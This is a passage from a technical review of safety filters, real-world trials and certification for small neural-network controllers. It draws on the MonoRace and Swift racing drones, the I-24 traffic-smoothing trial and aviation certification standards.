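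The newer designs provide little evidence on robust margins. Chung and Kousik mention stopping short of the boundary as an option, but test verified sets instead. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* argues that a formal guarantee generally requires knowledge of the plant, and leaves uncertain dynamics for later work. Its simulated plants followed the same equations as the filter, so its perfect safety record confirms that the method works as designed but provides no evidence of how it handles model errors.

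Findeisen and colleagues added a sideways gust. The safe cells allow only for undisturbed motion, so some drones left theirs even though every command satisfied the constraint. When the gust came from one direction, every drone blown off its route came back and made progress. Whether the drones reached the goal depended on the wind's direction.

### When no useful command is left

The filter may have no permitted command once a disturbance has pushed the plant out of the control-invariant set. Two constraints that are reasonable alone can also conflict. For example, a car may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid the car in front and at 3 m/s² or less to avoid being hit from behind. Zhao and colleagues assume that this never happens. ShardNet detects the problem but returns no command, and Chung and Kousik recommend pairing it with a backup policy. In the PS2-RL tests, model predictive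 shielding fell back on the linear controller for the base set, with no guarantee.

A filter can also leave the plant safe but stuck. In one maze, the filter stopped the drone before a bend. With the drone stationary, its sensor readings stayed the same, so the memoryless policy repeated the same output and the filter kept correcting it to zero acceleration. A policy trained with the filter got through the same bend because its output had a different sideways component, which left some forward acceleration after the correction. Zhao and colleagues show a similar case in which a network steers the plant into a gap between two obstacles and the filter acts too late to keep it from getting trapped. They observed this more often with filters added after training but give no count.

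### Finding the safe set in high dimensions

Every design for plants with inertia needs a control-invariant set. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that their method and similar ones remain limited to simple plants because such a set is hard to find.

PS2-RL replaces the grid of Hamilton-Jacobi analysis with simulated backup runs. The work of calculating how such a run depends on the starting state grows with the cube of the number of state variables, while the number of grid points grows exponentially. A learned backup can also come close to the largest possible set. With a backup horizon of three seconds instead of one, the learned set for the car in the lane at 5 metres a second covered 98.2% of the set that a grid calculation found. The grid calculation is impractical for the ten-variable quadrotor, so the evidence there is the larger share of states from which the backup recovered.

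A network can also represent the safe set directly, but the set it learns may include unsafe states. Chung and Kousik trained such a network with SAC for their small test plant, then used a solver to find and correct its errors. Their method avoids penalising states that only appear unsafe because of loose bounds, and it produced a verified set three times as large as an earlier method's. They warn that the solver scales poorly to larger plants and that correcting one error can create others.

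Chung and Kousik also ran ShardNet on the uncorrected learned set. Of 3,000 runs, 0.67% broke a safety limit, and in 0.17% the controller found no command that would keep the plant in the set. Neither happened on the verified sets. They consider the uncorrected version promising where a failure rate of about 1% is acceptable, but each run lasted only ten steps.

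## Trials on physical machines and what certification demands

Proofs and safety filters depend on a model of the plant, whereas real air, motors and sensors determine the outcome of a trial on the physical machine. The best practical evidence for small learned controllers comes from drone racing, where drones fly close to their physical limits and a bad command soon causes a crash.

### MonoRace

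In April 2025, a drone controlled by a small MLP won a tournament in Abu Dhabi against human world champions. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues built the system at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and describe it in *MonoRace* (2026). *Science Robotics* published the work in October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. TU Delft says 13 other autonomous drones competed.

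The indoor course was two laps through 11 square gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The organisers supplied the drone, which weighed 966 grams and carried one camera and an inertial measurement unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes). They allowed no external positioning system.

A separate network, not the MLP, processes each camera frame to find the gates. Conventional algorithms then compare the gates' corners in the image with their known positions to work out where the drone is. This position estimate relies on a map of the gates, although Live Science reports that the drone had no preloaded map. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements, combines the estimate with the inertial readings.

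The MLP then receives 24 numbers, including the drone's position, velocity and orientation relative to the next gate, its rotation rates, the speeds of its four rotors, and the location of the gate after that. It has three hidden layers of 64 units and outputs one command for each motor, 500 times a second. These layer sizes give 10,180 parameters, few enough to run on the drone's 480 MHz flight controller.

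Most learned drone controllers leave the motors to a conventional inner loop, but the network built by Bahnam and colleagues commands them directly and can take a motor command from zero to full in 2 milliseconds. They removed the inner loop because it responds unpredictably when the motors are near their limits. Without it, a bad command from the network reaches the motors without passing through a conventional controller.

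The team trained several policies with PPO and domain randomisation, and named each after its fastest real-world time over the two laps. M16 set the record of 16.56 seconds. The fastest human time in the published knockout results was 19.14 seconds. The drone reached 102 km/h on the competition track. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that a rival team's system, which used separate planning and control modules, reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial. The two systems also estimated their position differently, so the controller may explain only part of the speed gap.

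### How the drone failed

The TU Delft drone won the final, although neither it nor its human opponent recorded a finishing time. The most reliable policy, M23, succeeded in 38 of 43 flights, and Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the five failures to development or hardware problems. With so few flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is wide, from about 4% to 25%.

M17, which won the time trial, succeeded in five of seven flights. Both crashes began when accelerometer readings went past the sensor's limit of 16 g, because the policy produced thrust of up to seven times the drone's weight, on top of vibration and sensor noise. The position estimate then became wrong, and so did the network's input. The remedy replaced the accelerometer readings with predictions from a model of the drone whenever the two disagreed too much.

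M17 completed two of four flights before this change and all three after it. A policy that still failed half the time would complete three flights in a row one time in eight, so the flights alone are weak evidence that the change worked. Replaying data from the failed flights gave better evidence, because the corrected estimate showed the drone heading for the gate it hit.

Interference in the camera cable also corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted. In the worst case, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit another. Another flight ended in a crash when the camera stopped working altogether. In a separate four-drone race, the TU Delft drone flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other drones.

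These crashes do not show that the MLP produced bad commands for the state estimate it received. But Bahnam and colleagues note that the network assumes a perfect state estimate, which no drone has. They ran each policy 100 times in a simulator that varied the drone's parameters by up to 30%, and about 90% of runs succeeded. The simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the camera-based estimate.

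The reward also penalised crashing only lightly, which is reasonable for a racing drone with nobody on board. Five of the six competition policies earned 1 point for each metre of progress and lost 10 points for a crash. A crash therefore cancelled out ten metres of progress, and the drone also lost whatever it would have earned in the rest of the run.

### Swift and the reasons learned policies win races

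MonoRace followed Swift, which in 2022 became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots using only its own sensors. Swift's controller was an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units, also trained with PPO (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). It output the total thrust and three rotation rates, which a conventional PID controller turned into motor commands.

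Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions. It lost four races by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower, so it lost 32% of its races through collisions. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that human pilots with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of crashing. Swift had no information about its opponent's position and always flew for the fastest expected time.

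Swift's robustness depended on real flight data as well as reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it in simulation with a policy trained only on simplified physics, a policy trained with domain randomisation and a predictive controller. When the simulation included realistic sensor noise or aerodynamics, Swift was the only one to complete a lap. Its policy had extra training on models of the sensor and physics errors measured in about 50 seconds of real flight. The others improved when they had the same sensor-noise data, but they still did not finish reliably, as Swift did.

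Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, investigated why a learned policy beats optimal control, the family of methods that includes MPC. They compared their policy with two predictive controllers: trajectory tracking, which follows a precomputed fastest route on a fixed schedule, and contouring control, which follows a path but adjusts the timing during flight. The table shows average lap times and success rates.

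| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulator with the model used for design | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | No lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | No lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The predictive controllers were faster when their model was accurate. But the fastest possible trajectory uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections. If a weak battery or extra drag puts the drone behind schedule, it cannot catch up, and the controller may cut a corner and hit a gate.

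Song and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning was the better optimiser or had a better objective. They trained one network to follow the same trajectory under the same cost as MPC. It followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC, and both failed in the realistic simulator. A second network, trained with the same algorithm to make progress towards the next gate, passed every gate in that simulator. Neither network had domain randomisation, so the difference came from the objective. A network rewarded for progress can take another route after a disturbance, whereas one rewarded for tracking steers back towards a planned trajectory that may no longer be feasible.

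This result is about racing. Earlier researchers had made trajectory tracking succeed in every real flight, with laps of 6.12 seconds, by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver. The learned policy was 13% faster but failed in 15% of its tests, so the slower controller would be the obvious choice for a vehicle with passengers.

Song and colleagues' learned policy flew a more powerful drone at up to 108 km/h and completed all 15 laps over five flights. It kept control even with an old battery whose voltage dropped sharply. But external cameras supplied a nearly perfect state estimate. Even if the laps were independent, 15 without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% per lap.

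*Race to Recovery* (2026) also calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach for cars at the limit of handling. Its evidence for superhuman lap times by a car comes from the racing simulator Gran Turismo.

### Trials with people on board

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tested 100 partly automated cars in ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when one driver brakes and each driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, until traffic stops. A car that holds a steadier speed can use the gap in front of it to absorb the wave.

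*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang et al., 2024) covers the development of the learned controllers, from the simulator and reward to deployment on the road. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls the test the largest to use automated vehicles to smooth traffic.

The main protection was the driver. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the consortium trained more than 150 drivers and sent them on two fixed routes along a stretch of road monitored by cameras. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a separate one-car test on the same highway, in which the controller set the car's acceleration only while the driver had adaptive cruise control engaged. The driver could first engage cruise control only above 20 miles an hour, and some events switched it off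 automatically. A researcher in the passenger seat monitored the computer. That controller was hand-designed, so these details may not all apply to the 100 cars.

Suppose that each of the 100 cars had driven for 20 hours without a crash caused by its controller. Those 2,000 hours would rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates above about one in 670 hours. The result would also depend on the drivers, because a driver who brakes just before a dangerous moment may prevent a crash that the controller would have caused. To judge the controller alone, engineers would need to know how often drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) repeats the usual estimate, by Kalra and Paddock, that proving an automated car safe by driving it would take billions of kilometres.

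In April 2024 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced that machine-learning agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights. The announcement did not give the agents' network architecture, so the flights are not clear evidence about MLPs.

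The development team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Frequent changes are normal in a research programme, but they make the flights hard to combine into one safety record, because each flight tests only the version on board.

### Commands that oscillate

Hardware tests can also reveal faults that do no harm in simulation. An early policy from Bahnam and colleagues switched almost exclusively between the lowest and highest motor commands, and the motors overheated.

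Rewarding speed encourages such extremes. The quickest way to move a cart to a target with limited force is to push as hard as possible for the first half of the distance and brake as hard as possible for the second. This requires only one switch, but the output of a network that reproduces it has to change very steeply around the switching point, so small sensor errors that vary between cycles can flip the command repeatedly.

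Flipping the command between zero and full may barely affect the flight. In the model that Bahnam and colleagues used for training, a rotor takes about 25 milliseconds to complete most of a change in speed. If the command flips every 2 milliseconds, the rotor's speed varies by only about 4% of its range, so the drone flies almost as if the command were steady at one half.

The motors, however, can get much hotter. Heat in a winding grows with the square of the current, so a current that alternates between 0 and 2 amperes produces twice as much heat as a steady 1 ampere, although the average current is the same. The simulator did not model motor temperature, so overheating could not lower the return.

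Rapid switching also shakes the frame, especially near one of the frame's natural frequencies. Vibration contributed to the accelerometer failures in MonoRace, although Bahnam and colleagues do not trace it to oscillating commands. Some of the small policies that Cao and colleagues had checked in simulation also oscillated on a real cart-pole.

The usual remedy is a penalty on changes in the command. Bahnam and colleagues used

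$$p_k=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{4}\max\big(|u_{i,k}-u_{i,k-1}|-\Delta,\ 0\big),$$

where $u_{i,k}$ is the command to motor $i$ at step $k$ and $\Delta$ is the largest change that carries no penalty. For M17, $\lambda$ was 0.005 and $\Delta$ was 0.3. If commands run from 0 to 1, switching all four motors from zero to full costs 0.014 points. At 20 metres a second, the drone earns 0.2 points for its progress in one 10-millisecond step of the simulator. The penalty is therefore large enough to discourage switching that gains nothing, but a sharp command that gains even a little time is still worthwhile.

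For M16 the penalty for the same switch was 0.2 points, 14 times as large, and M16 was still the fastest policy. Many other training settings had also changed, so this does not show that the penalty was harmless. Bahnam and colleagues had also tried penalising low motor commands but found the penalty on changes more effective. They do not report motor temperatures with and without the penalty on changes. The other four competition policies, including the reliable M23, did not have this penalty.

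Swift's reward penalised the square of the change in command between steps, which favours gradual adjustments. A change of 1 in a single step incurs ten times the penalty of the same change spread evenly over ten steps. The penalty depends on the previous command, which a memoryless network does not retain, so Kaufmann and colleagues included that command among the network's 31 inputs.

A penalty discourages oscillation but does not prevent it. An engineer who needs a hard limit can put a rate limiter after the network to cap how far each command may move in one cycle. With a cap of 0.3, a motor command cannot jump from zero to full in one cycle, whatever the network's weights, but an emergency command would need four cycles to take full effect. The limiter also stores its last output, and a safety proof has to account for this extra state.

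### The certification target for aircraft

Certification of large aeroplanes starts from the consequences of a failure. European and American guidance sets a target probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, one expected to cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rules also require that no single failure can cause such a condition. A drone that depends on one camera would not meet that requirement if a crash could be catastrophic, no matter how rarely the camera failed.

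Test flights alone cannot demonstrate such a rate. By the test-count formula, demonstrating it at 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, while M23's 43 flights total roughly 17 minutes.

Engineers reach such low rates by combining layers of protection. Suppose a learned controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and a backup misses one in 100,000 of those failures. Together they fail dangerously once in a billion hours. Demonstrating the controller's failure rate would take about 30,000 hours of testing without a dangerous failure, which is expensive but possible. A combination of proof and testing could establish the backup's miss rate.

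Multiplying the failure probabilities of the controller and its backup is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the controller does. A policy and its safety filter often use the same state estimate. If a saturated accelerometer corrupts that estimate, the policy can give a dangerous command and the filter can let it through. Installing identical copies of the network does not help, because they make the same mistake when given the same input. The backup needs different sensors or a different way of estimating the state, and preferably both.

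### Rules for software that nobody wrote line by line

A design error in software produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, in every aircraft that carries the software, unlike a wire that breaks at random. Regulators therefore examine how engineers developed the software rather than relying on a failure rate. For the most critical functions, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. This is difficult for an MLP, since none of MonoRace's 10,180 parameters corresponds to an individual requirement.

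The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance, which adds requirements on the training data, the training process and the checks on the finished model. The agency's 2024 guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, but leaves reinforcement learning for later.

The omission matters because reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples with correct answers for an inspector to examine. The policy generates its own data in a simulator, and the reward replaces the correct answers. An inspector would have to assess whether the simulator covers real flight conditions and whether the reward ranks outcomes acceptably. For example, a crash penalty that only cancels the reward for ten metres of progress would be hard to defend in a passenger aircraft.

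One possible solution is to train a second network by supervised learning to copy the first. Doing so would produce a fixed data set, but the inspector would still need evidence that the first network's commands were right.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a process for certifying machine learning in aviation. The process, which SAE calls ARP6983, was still a draft in 2025. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to guide manufacturers in arguing that a vehicle's AI components are acceptably safe. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Following it does not by itself establish that a particular controller is safe.

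Trials can still supply evidence that a certification case needs. A single crash can refute a claim of safety, as it did for the wheeled robot that hit an obstacle in the middle of its path. Trials also reveal effects missing from the simulator, such as the overheated motors and the corrupted images, and can test the bounds assumed in proofs and filters. On MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces, moments and motor speeds were mostly, but not always, within 30% of the model's values. The drone completed the lap, but a proof that allowed for deviations of only up to 30% would not have covered the whole flight.

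A season of trials also loses some of its value when engineers retrain the network. Bahnam and colleagues produced M16 by retraining M17 with a different reward and different randomisation. M17's flights still provide evidence about the airframe, the sensors and the position estimate, but they do not show how often M16 will crash.
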